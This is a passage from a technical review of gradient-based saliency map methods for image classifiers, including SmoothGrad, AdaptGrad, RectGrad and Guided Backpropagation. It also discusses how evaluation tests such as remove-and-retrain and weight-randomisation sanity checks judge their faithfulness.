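Localisation measures the fraction of top-ranked pixels that lie in a box around the digit. The box covers a quarter of the image, so a random map would score about 0.25. To measure faithfulness, the researchers blackened random sets of 32 pixels and correlated the drop in the classifier's score with the total value the map gave those pixels. Instability is the largest change in the map under small changes to the image, and sparseness measures how much a few pixels dominate the map.

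SmoothGrad accounts for most of the improvement in localisation, and NoiseGrad adds only 0.009. NoiseGrad's clearest advantage is stability. Faithfulness rises by only 0.006 from the plain gradient to SmoothGrad, while the scores for individual images vary by about 0.15 around each average. Averaging thus moved the highlights onto the digit without making the map much better at predicting the effect of blacking out pixels. But tests that remove pixels have their own problems, so this is weak evidence that faithfulness stayed the same.

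On ImageNet, the appendix of *NoiseGrad* reports localisation scores of 0.548 for the plain gradient, 0.688 for SmoothGrad, 0.685 for NoiseGrad and 0.747 for FusionGrad. The faithfulness correlations were all close to zero, between 0.021 and 0.041. Bykov and colleagues question whether object outlines can serve as ground truth for natural photographs, since a classifier may use the background. They kept the scores for such photographs out of the main paper.

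Their comparison of six networks trained on the digit images also bears on the shattering hypothesis. They calculated the probability that a pixel inside the digit's box ranks above one outside it. For three ResNets, SmoothGrad raised this probability from 0.91–0.93 to 0.96–0.98. For two VGG networks, which have no skip connections, the plain gradient already scored 0.96 and 0.97, and SmoothGrad changed this by at most 0.01. If shattering were the main cause of noise, the ResNets should have had the cleaner gradients and gained less from averaging. This suggests that ResNets have another source of noise, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the networks differ in other ways too.

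The experiments also do not establish why SmoothGrad works. As Bykov and colleagues added more noise to the weights, the maps improved until accuracy had dropped by about 5%, then got worse. Their explanation predicts this because it requires some of the altered networks to have a decision boundary close to the image. But ordinary averaging would give a similar curve, because too little noise would leave the fluctuations in place and too much would ruin the network.

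NoiseGrad is also slower, because a network usually has more weights than an image has pixel values. With plain gradients on a ResNet-18, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad for the same number of samples.

### AdaptGrad: noise that depends on the pixel

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, noticed that SmoothGrad's maps still contain specks when averaging more copies no longer changes them. They attribute the specks to copies with pixel values outside the valid range. For example, adding noise to a nearly white pixel will often make it brighter than white, a value that never occurs in the network's training images. When they made 50 copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected.

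Their method, AdaptGrad, which they presented again in *AdaptGrad* (2025), gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2))

The numerator is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range. The confidence level c sets how rarely a noisy value may leave the range, and erf⁻¹, the inverse of the error function, converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. At the recommended c = 0.95, the denominator is about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of 0.22, slightly more than SmoothGrad's 0.2, while a dark pixel at 0.1 gets only 0.045. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the expected share of out-of-range values falls from 16.0% to 1.4%.

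Zhou and colleagues show maps with finer detail, such as the facial features of a red fox. Their main numerical result is for sparseness. On the network VGG16, the plain gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561, and the order was the same on Inception v3 and ResNet-50. The differences are small, and sparseness doesn't depend on where the highlights are, so a map with a single bright speck in the sky would score very well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such scores evaluate an explanation only indirectly.

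The AdaptGrad paper's explanation of the remaining specks depends partly on its definition of "inherent noise". It defines the term as the probability that a noisy value leaves the valid range, and shows that AdaptGrad lowers this probability. It doesn't separately measure how much of the visible specks comes from out-of-range values. AdaptGrad also adds less noise to dark and bright pixels, so it smooths them less. The paper acknowledges that this may leave more of the original gradient noise in the map.

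The two-pixel image is an extreme case because both pixels are black, so AdaptGrad adds no noise and the map stays at (1, 5). SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives half of its copies an impossible negative background value, but the exact average removes the ripple with or without those copies. In a real network, noise on other pixels also changes the gradient at a black one, so some smoothing would remain. But in the original experiments, SmoothGrad helped most on photographs of an object against a pure white or black background, and AdaptGrad adds the least noise to such backgrounds.

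## What the averaged map measures

SmoothGrad's maps usually look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they describe a different function. The exact average over all noisy copies of an image is the gradient of a smoothed class score:

S̃_σ(x) = E[S_c(x + ε)], where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

This function, the convolution of S_c with a Gaussian, gives each image the average score of its noisy versions. The more closely this smoothed score resembles the original, the more we can learn about the classifier from an averaged map.

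### The gradient of a smoothed score

To see why the two are equal, raise pixel i of the original image by a small amount h. The noise doesn't depend on the image, so the same pixel rises by h in every noisy copy. The change in the average score is therefore the average of the changes in the copies' scores. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

∂S̃_σ(x)/∂x_i = E[∂S_c(x + ε)/∂x_i]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from a limited number of noisy copies. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the equation holds if the score is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks meet these conditions because they consist of finitely many linear pieces, so their gradients are bounded, and a noisy copy has zero probability of landing on a border between pieces.

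Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, use another form of the same average, known as Stein's lemma:

E[∂S_c(x + ε)/∂x_i] = E[ε_i S_c(x + ε)] / σ²

The right-hand side contains only scores and noise, with no gradient, and equals the slope of the best-fit straight line of the copies' scores against the noise in pixel i. SmoothGrad therefore shows how the score tends to change with that pixel when all the pixels vary at random by about σ, while a plain gradient map shows how the score responds to a tiny change in one pixel. The two maps agree for a linear classifier, but for any other classifier they can differ and both be correct.

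In the two-pixel example, smoothing with σ = 0.1 shrinks the ripple's height from 0.1 to less than a millionth and leaves the object pixel's slope unchanged. The averaged map is the exact gradient of this smoothed score. It also predicts well how the original score responds to larger pixel changes, because the ripple changes that score only slightly.

The noise level σ determines which variation remains in the averaged map. Since taking a gradient amplifies fast variation and averaging damps it, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes the two together as a band-pass filter. For a wave sin(ωx) in a single pixel, the averaged gradient has an amplitude proportional to ω e^(−(ωσ)²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ. With σ = 0.02, SmoothGrad is most sensitive to waves with ω = 50, the frequency of the ripple in the example. With σ = 0.1, it is most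 sensitive to waves with ω = 10, which are five times as long.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* warns that squared SmoothGrad maps can be inconsistent across noise levels. It proposes SpectralLens, a method that combines several frequency bands.

### Averaging absolute values or squares

Taking absolute values before averaging changes what the map measures, while taking them afterward only changes how it looks. In the two-pixel example, the background pixel's average absolute slope is 3.2. A score with that constant slope would rise by 3.2 as the pixel went from black to white, but the real score never changes by more than 0.2.

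Two variants of SmoothGrad have the same property. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance across the noisy copies. These are the exact values for the two-pixel example at σ = 0.1:

| Quantity | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Average absolute gradient | 1 | 3.2 |
| Average squared gradient (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 1 | 12.5 |
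| Variance of the gradient (VarGrad) | 0 | 12.5 |

The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore equals the squared SmoothGrad map plus VarGrad, which restores the fluctuations that SmoothGrad was designed to remove.

Researchers don't use these names consistently. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the averaged map, which would give the background pixel almost 0 instead of 12.5. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues average the squares and report that this was the default in the public SmoothGrad code. A map labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore show either quantity.

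### Smoothing as a series of derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, which appears to contradict the identity above. They wrote the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and then averaged. The odd powers of the noise cancel because the noise is symmetric, and the even powers remain. For a single pixel with gradient M(x), the result is

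E[M(x + ε)] = M(x) + (σ²/2) M⁽²⁾(x) + (σ⁴/8) M⁽⁴⁾(x) + …

where M⁽²⁾ and M⁽⁴⁾ are the second and fourth derivatives of M. Seo and colleagues found no term in this series that corresponded to smoothing. They concluded that SmoothGrad adds higher-order derivatives to the plain gradient.

Adding those derivatives is what smooths the gradient, however. The second derivative is negative at a peak and positive in a trough, so the first added term lowers peaks and fills troughs. In the two-pixel example, M is 5 cos(50x₂), and differentiating it twice multiplies it by −2,500. At x₂ = 0 the series becomes

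5 × (1 − 1250σ² + (1250σ²)²/2 − …) = 5e^(−1250σ²)

Averaging gives this same value, so the two accounts are mathematically consistent. Only the claim that no smoothing takes place conflicts with the identity.

The series is harder to apply to real classifiers because it requires a score with continuous higher derivatives everywhere the noise can reach. A ReLU network's second derivative is zero inside each linear region and undefined at the borders, so the series would return the plain gradient even if most noisy copies fell in regions with other gradients. Seo and colleagues reply that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives, as the ripple shows. The first few terms can also be a poor approximation when the noise is large. At σ = 0.1, the first two add up to −57.5, while the whole series adds up to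 0.00002. Seo and colleagues did not test their formulas on a network because computing all the derivatives is intractable.

They also proved, under the same assumptions, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. Any part of the gradient that is the same for every copy doesn't affect the variance. In the example, the object pixel would get 0 from VarGrad even if its slope were 1,000 instead of 1. A bright pixel in a VarGrad map therefore marks an unstable gradient, which need not be large at the original image. The VarGrad and gradient maps may still look related, since a trained network's gradients may vary most where they are large.

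### Stability and distance from the original map

Networks trained on different samples of the same data can have quite different gradient maps. Ye and Farnia studied whether averaging reduces these differences. They derived an upper bound on how much a map can be expected to change when one training example changes. For SmoothGrad, the bound equals the plain gradient's bound multiplied by a factor proportional to

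σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

Here β limits how fast the slope of the training loss can change, and c sets the size of the training steps. If βc = 1, doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29%. The improvement comes from Stein's lemma, which expresses the averaged gradient in terms of scores. If two networks give similar scores to the noisy copies, their averaged gradients must be similar, even when their plain gradients are not.

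A second bound limits the distance between the averaged map and the plain one to Λσ√m, where m is the number of pixel values and Λ depends on the network's weights. Ye and Farnia conclude that more noise makes the averaged map more stable and moves it further from the plain one.

Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the actual instability falls or that the actual distance grows. In the two-pixel example, the distance levels off at 5 once the ripple has gone. For very small σ, the stability factor is greater than 1, so SmoothGrad's bound is worse than the plain gradient's. The proofs concern simple layered networks with bounded weights. The distance bound also requires an activation function whose slope changes gradually, which rules out ReLU.

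The same pattern appeared in experiments on networks that don't meet these assumptions. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for 512 test images. For SmoothGrad, they averaged over 100 copies of each image with 15% noise. A standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.163 for plain gradients to 0.227 for SmoothGrad. The overlap between the 500 brightest pixels in each map, as a share of all the pixels bright in either, rose from 6.1% to 12.2%. Even with SmoothGrad, the two networks shared only about 110 of their 500 brightest pixels. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the plain map grew steadily with the noise.

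Averaging also usually helped when the networks had different architectures. Between ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T, the overlap rose from 2.5% to 6.8%. The similarity measure did not always improve, and it stayed at 0.201 between Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T.

Ye and Farnia call closeness to the plain gradient map "fidelity", which is different from faithfulness. If a bright speck is gradient noise, removing it lowers fidelity but makes the map more faithful. Stability is also different from faithfulness. Two networks may use different pixels, and a map that hid this difference would be more stable but less faithful. Ye and Farnia recommend favouring fidelity when looking for the cause of a misclassification, and stability when using a network to learn about the data.

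### The remove-and-retrain test

Hooker and colleagues tested saliency maps by deleting the pixels the maps ranked highest. They first checked how much such tests are affected by the fact that the altered images differed from the training images. When they deleted a random 90% of pixels from ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. After retraining on images with the same kind of damage, it reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, but the original classifier could not use it.

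Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

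A larger fall in accuracy counts as a better map. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also deleted pixels at random and pixels chosen by a Sobel filter, which finds edges without consulting any classifier. They used ImageNet, the bird photographs of Birdsnap and the dishes of Food-101, and averaged 15 noisy copies per map. Without any deletion, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food-101. After deletion it was:

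| Ranking | Birdsnap, 50% deleted | Birdsnap, 90% deleted | Food-101, 50% deleted | Food-101, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1% | 38.1% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Sobel filter | 56.3% | 44.3% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 58.3% | 56.1% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 33.0% | 12.4% | 64.8% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 33.2% | 9.2% | 67.4% | 15.7% |

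Plain SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient it was meant to improve, and much worse than deleting pixels at random. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy on Food-101 by only 1.4 points.

The sign of the gradient is probably part of the reason. The ranking put the most positive pixels first, so the 10% that remained were the most negative ones, which can influence the score just as strongly. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels. On Food-101, networks given only SmoothGrad's most positive 10% of pixels reached 83.3%, compared with 68.1% for a random 10%. Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking contained nearly all the information needed to name the dish. SmoothGrad's worse result than random deletion is therefore weak evidence about the maps people usually look at, which show absolute values.

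Removing the gradient's sign can't by itself explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad succeed, because squaring a single gradient made it only slightly better than random deletion. The two methods performed similarly because, for many images, the average gradient was small compared with its variation between copies, which supports the idea that gradients fluctuate strongly at this noise level. But Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to delete whole objects, so the fluctuations may be strongest on the object. If so, the part of the gradient that SmoothGrad averages away contains information about where the object is.

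### Objections to ROAR

ROAR evaluates one network's saliency map by training another network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that conclusions from the retrained network may not hold for the original. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. A faithful map would rank the water highest, but a new network trained without the water could learn to recognise the ships themselves, and accuracy might hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide a good ranking, and they delete several fractions of the pixels partly to detect this. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), which adapts ROAR to text, deals with redundancy by recomputing the importance scores after each round of deletion and retraining.

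*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the deleted pixels as a clue to the class. If a map traces a bird precisely, deleting its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and accuracy stays high because the map was good. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called ROAD that fills the gaps with noisy interpolations from neighbouring pixels, which makes the hole harder to detect.

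The shape of the deleted area affects the ROAR result even when it has nothing to do with the classifier. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one method's finished maps improved their ROAR result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each image in CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. Accuracy was 71.0% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. With 90% deleted, the accuracies were 62.0% and 5.3%.

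They also blurred finished maps from several methods, including SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence from random rectangles, which contain no information about the classifier, because blurring might improve a noisy ranking without adding information.

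SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to mark whole objects, which improves their ROAR scores because ROAR gives better scores to maps that mark connected areas. A fall in accuracy, which Hooker and colleagues took as a good indication of a high-quality map, can also result from deleting a random rectangle. Song and colleagues recommend reporting any ROAR score together with a measure of how patchy the deleted areas are.

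### From a cleaner map to a more faithful one

Inspection by eye and the localisation scores in *NoiseGrad* provide reasonable evidence that averaged maps are cleaner. The maps would also be more faithful only if averaging removed nothing except gradient noise and the remaining highlights showed what the classifier uses.

Averaging removes variation because it is fast, however much influence it has. Suppose the ripple in the two-pixel example were ten times as high:

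S(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + sin(50x₂)

The background pixel can now change the score by 2, twice as much as the object pixel can. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 still gives it a value of only 0.0002. The map looks as clean as before, but it hides the more influential pixel. Changes too small for a person to notice can also alter the predictions of real classifiers. Bacha and George say it is still uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

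The remaining highlights describe the smoothed score, which is the average of the classifier's scores over noisy copies of the image. They would be exactly right for a system that based its prediction on that average, but an ordinary classifier processes the clean image once. Bykov and colleagues found that noise of the usual strength changed the predicted class of some copies, so part of an averaged map may describe how the classifier handles noisy images.

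Direct tests of faithfulness don't settle whether averaging removes noise or real sensitivity. SmoothGrad barely improved the faithfulness score in *NoiseGrad*, and its poor ROAR result depends on how the test treats negative values. For a single image, it is more informative to take the pixels that averaging darkened in the map, vary them in the image by up to about σ, and record the class score. If the score hardly changes, averaging has probably removed noise, but if it changes a lot, the plain map was showing a real sensitivity that the averaged map hides.

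## Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Kim and colleagues argue that a trained network doesn't filter out irrelevant parts of the image before it computes the class score, so the gradient can flow back to them and produce bright specks in the background. SmoothGrad's averaging should be enough to remove the specks if they come from fluctuations in the gradient, but it might not remove them if they have this other cause.

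### Open paths for the gradient

A ReLU unit passes the gradient back only if its input, called the pre-activation, was positive. A pixel can therefore have a non-zero gradient only if at least one chain of units with positive pre-activations connects it to the class score. Kim and colleagues suggest that background features often meet this condition, even though they matter little for the decision.

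Irrelevant features can plausibly pass through a convolutional network because it applies every filter at every position. A filter that responds to the fur of a dog may also respond to the grass behind it. Later layers can give the grass a small weight, but some gradient will still reach the grass pixels unless the contributions from different paths cancel exactly.

An open path explains why the gradient isn't zero, but not why it is large. Kim and colleagues therefore traced the gradient backward through Inception v4, a network trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a lighter against a uniform background, the gradients in irrelevant regions were relatively small near the output but large at the pixels. They attribute this to repeated multiplication, which makes small errors grow exponentially from layer to layer. But the object's gradient is multiplied just as many times, so this alone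 doesn't explain why the background's gradient grows faster than the object's.

### A patch that carries no information

To test whether a saliency map can highlight useless pixels, Kim and colleagues covered the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10×10 patch of random pixel values. Because the patch was identical in every image, it could not help a network tell a frog from a truck. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the ordinary images.

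The plain gradient maps still highlighted the patch, including its inner 8×8 pixels. These pixels are the better test because the first layer's 3×3 filters mix patch and image along the edge. The researchers then summed the absolute values inside the patch for several methods. The sums were non-trivial for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient multiplied by the input, but small for DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image instead of derivatives.

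Averaging should remove most of a gradient that only fluctuates, so the background brightness that remains after SmoothGrad suggests that fluctuation is not the only cause. Some of that brightness may be sampling error, however.

The experiment shows that a map can highlight pixels that carry no information about the class. Kim and colleagues call such a map untruthful, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Since the patch never changed during training, training did little to make the network insensitive to it. A unit that receives input only from the patch adds the same amount to the score for every image, so its weights can stay large without reducing accuracy. Altering the patch would then change the score. In that case the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity, even though the patch is useless for telling classes apart.

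Kim and colleagues don't report testing whether the predictions change when the patch is replaced with a different one, which would show how much this sensitivity matters. Real backgrounds vary from photograph to photograph, so a network that reacted strongly to irrelevant ones would make mistakes in training and learn to react less. The fixed patch may therefore exaggerate the problem. Kim and colleagues warn that their result doesn't imply that all the noise in saliency maps comes from irrelevant features.

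### Covering activations inside the network

The hypothesis also assumes that the background matters less to the decision than the object does. To check this, Kim and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly, ten from each class, and outlined the objects. They covered the network's activations at background positions, a few at a time and in random order, and did the same for object positions. After each step they recorded the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and they averaged the results over 50 random orders.

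Covering the object's activations had the larger effect on the margin. This supports the assumption for these images, though it doesn't show that the background had no influence. Object and background are also imperfectly separated in deeper layers. A unit in this network's fourth convolutional layer has a receptive field of about 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 image, so many "background" activations will depend partly on object pixels.

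There is little evidence yet for the hypothesis's central claim, that irrelevant features pass through the network about as easily as relevant ones. Kim and colleagues visually inspected the activations for several images with noisy maps and saw no significant difference in how the network kept or dropped the two kinds of feature. They left quantifying this to a future study.

### Rectified Gradient

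If the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features on the way forward, one can try to filter them out on the way back. Kim and colleagues do this with Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, which changes the rule for passing a gradient back through a ReLU unit:

R_i^(l) = R_i^(l+1) if a_i^(l) · R_i^(l+1) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here a_i^(l) is the activation of unit i in layer l, R_i^(l+1) is the gradient that reaches the unit from above, and R_i^(l) is the gradient it passes down. The product of activation and gradient estimates how much the unit contributes to the class score. The threshold τ is the q-th percentile of these products within the layer, so with q = 98 only the top 2% of units pass gradient down. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero. A pixel encoded as 0 therefore stays dark, as it does in other methods that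 multiply by the input.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the rule with a single layer of four units, whose output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ plus a constant. For activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the different backward rules pass on these gradients:

| Unit | Activation | Arriving gradient | Product | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation | RectGrad, q = 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
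| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

The 74th percentile of the four products lies between 3 and 20, so only unit 2 gets through. Unit 1 would rank first by activation alone, but it adds only 3 to the output. Unit 4 would rank first by gradient alone, but it is off and adds nothing. Unit 3 would rank first by the absolute value of the product because it has the largest effect, but that effect lowers the score. When Kim and colleagues used absolute values in all layers but the last, the maps often missed the object's distinguishing features or highlighted the background.

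Deconvolution, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, blocks negative gradients but ignores whether the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation requires both a positive gradient and a positive activation. This is the same as requiring their product to exceed zero, so RectGrad with τ = 0 gives the Guided Backpropagation map multiplied by the input, with negative values removed. Deconvolution fits the same scheme if one adds a tiny positive number to every activation.

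### How the threshold changes the picture

Maps of cabbage butterfly photographs were incomprehensible with q = 0, possibly because the rule lets the gradient flow through inactive units. At q = 0, the threshold is the lowest product in the layer, which is usually negative. An inactive unit's product is zero, so it exceeds a negative threshold. In the four-unit layer, unit 4 would pass on its full gradient of 1,000.

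The maps improved quickly up to q = 20 and then hardly changed until q = 80. Kim and colleagues think this is because most activations in a ReLU network are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero over this range, so the maps resemble those of Guided Backpropagation. Between q = 80 and q = 90, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass that might help identify it. Above q = 95, they showed mainly the spots on its wings.

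A user can therefore make the flowers appear or disappear by changing q, without changing the network. For their ImageNet comparisons, Kim and colleagues chose q = 98, which left almost no background noise.

Such a threshold makes any map sparse, so they also kept only the top 5% of values in the other methods' maps. RectGrad still put less of its total attribution on the background of the 100 outlined images. They explain that RectGrad applies its threshold at every layer, whereas thresholding only the final map happens after the noise has grown as large as the signal.

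They also used ROAR, the test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains the network. Lower scores are better, and averaged over the fractions deleted, RectGrad scored 0.5385, the gradient multiplied by the input 0.5408, SmoothGrad 0.5536 and random deletion 0.5562. With only three networks trained for each fraction, differences this small mean little. RectGrad had a clearer lead in the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and deletes the rest, and where lower is also better. It scored 0.3382, compared with 0.3928 for DeepLIFT and 0.4438 for random pixels. But the shape of the remaining area is again a clue to the class, so the test favours maps that trace the object.

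### Recovering the image instead of explaining the decision

Editing the backward pass can make a map look sharp for reasons unrelated to the network's decision, a risk that averaging gradients does not carry. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that this happens to Guided Backpropagation in a simple network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, an output layer and random weights. With enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is for, while the plain gradient map is random noise.

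A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) illustrates the reason. Each filter is a pair of random weights, and it is active on this patch only if its first weight is positive. Among the active filters, the first weight averages 0.8 standard deviations and the second averages zero, so the average filter, (0.8, 0), points in the same direction as the patch. The plain gradient multiplies each active filter by a random output weight that is as often negative as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative output weights, so the remaining filters add up to a copy of the patch.

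Small filters make it easy to copy the input image. For 3×3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimate that a close copy needs at most about a thousand filters. A network without convolutions, where every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't directly apply to a trained classifier. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers the image only partially, because the first layer's filters mostly respond to edges and patches without edges drop out of the map. This would explain why Guided Backpropagation gives such clean backgrounds. A blank wall would disappear because it has no edges, whether or not the classifier uses it.

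Their experiments on VGG-16 support this account. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient maps differed much more between classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the Guided Backpropagation map. They then replaced the trained weights in the network's last, fully connected layers with random ones. This made almost no difference to the Guided Backpropagation map, although these layers turn the features into class scores.

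### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this last idea into a general test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the weights of Inception v3 cumulatively in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They ran the same tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

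The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images. These networks could only memorise the labels, because nothing in an image predicted its label any more. The researchers compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
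| SmoothGrad | Not among the clear passes or failures | Map changes substantially |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map shows no change | Map changes but still highlights most of the digit |

Grad-CAM also passed. For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the ranking included signs, the similarity fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline came from the photograph, which both methods multiply by gradients to make the map.

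Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, and to a copy with random weights. The two maps were nearly indistinguishable, and either would look reasonable to a viewer because both trace the bones. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produced images very similar to some saliency maps. They conclude that visual inspection is a poor way to judge whether a map depends on the model. That conclusion also applies to much of the early evidence for SmoothGrad, although its maps did change with the labels.

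Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that part of the result for Guided Backpropagation came from a bug, which had kept its maps identical when early layers were randomised. In their own tests, the maps did change at that stage but stayed the same when only the last layer was random. The main objection still holds, because a map that doesn't depend on the last layer cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

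### Does Rectified Gradient escape the objection?

RectGrad is a stricter version of Guided Backpropagation, so it might have the same fault. Kim and colleagues argued that the proof by Nie and colleagues doesn't cover RectGrad, because the proof relies on normally distributed random values, which the product of activation and gradient is not, and because RectGrad's threshold varies from layer to layer. They also repeated the test with altered images. RectGrad's maps often changed greatly when a tiny alteration changed the predicted class, and when they didn't, the other methods' maps changed little too.

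The first reason has not held up well. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proved a more general version of the result. It covers a family of backward rules that includes Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, and the weights no longer need to be normally distributed, only to have no preferred direction. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, all these rules approximately return the input image. Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for how much each pixel matters, and don't conclude that the maps are useless.

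The test with altered images is also weaker than it looks. Altering an image changes activations throughout the network, and RectGrad uses those activations to decide which units pass the gradient. Its map can therefore change even if it depends little on the chosen class. Randomising the last layer is a better test because it leaves all the activations below unchanged. RectGrad failed this test when Sixt and colleagues ran it with the recommended q = 98. They add that methods that only average gradients, such as SmoothGrad, don't have this problem.

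### Criticism of the randomisation tests

A method can fail the test for reasons other than its own flaws. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. It used images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label, so that a trained network and a random one should have clearly different maps. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also vary with how the weights are randomised. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, and that the maps then differ because the gradient is noisier.

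*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that noise can help a method pass these checks. The checks often compare a method's maps before and after randomisation, and give a better score when the maps are less similar. Two maps of pure random noise have almost no similarity, so they would score very well despite containing no information about the network. A noisy gradient benefits in the same way.

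They also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no layer above them can, so the lake should stay dark even when the upper layers are random. Strong activations tend to remain influential too. Suppose a unit has two equally large groups of inputs, and the activations in one are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By their formula, with random weights the weaker group would outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, randomising a single layer may barely change the class scores, and then the map shouldn't change much either.

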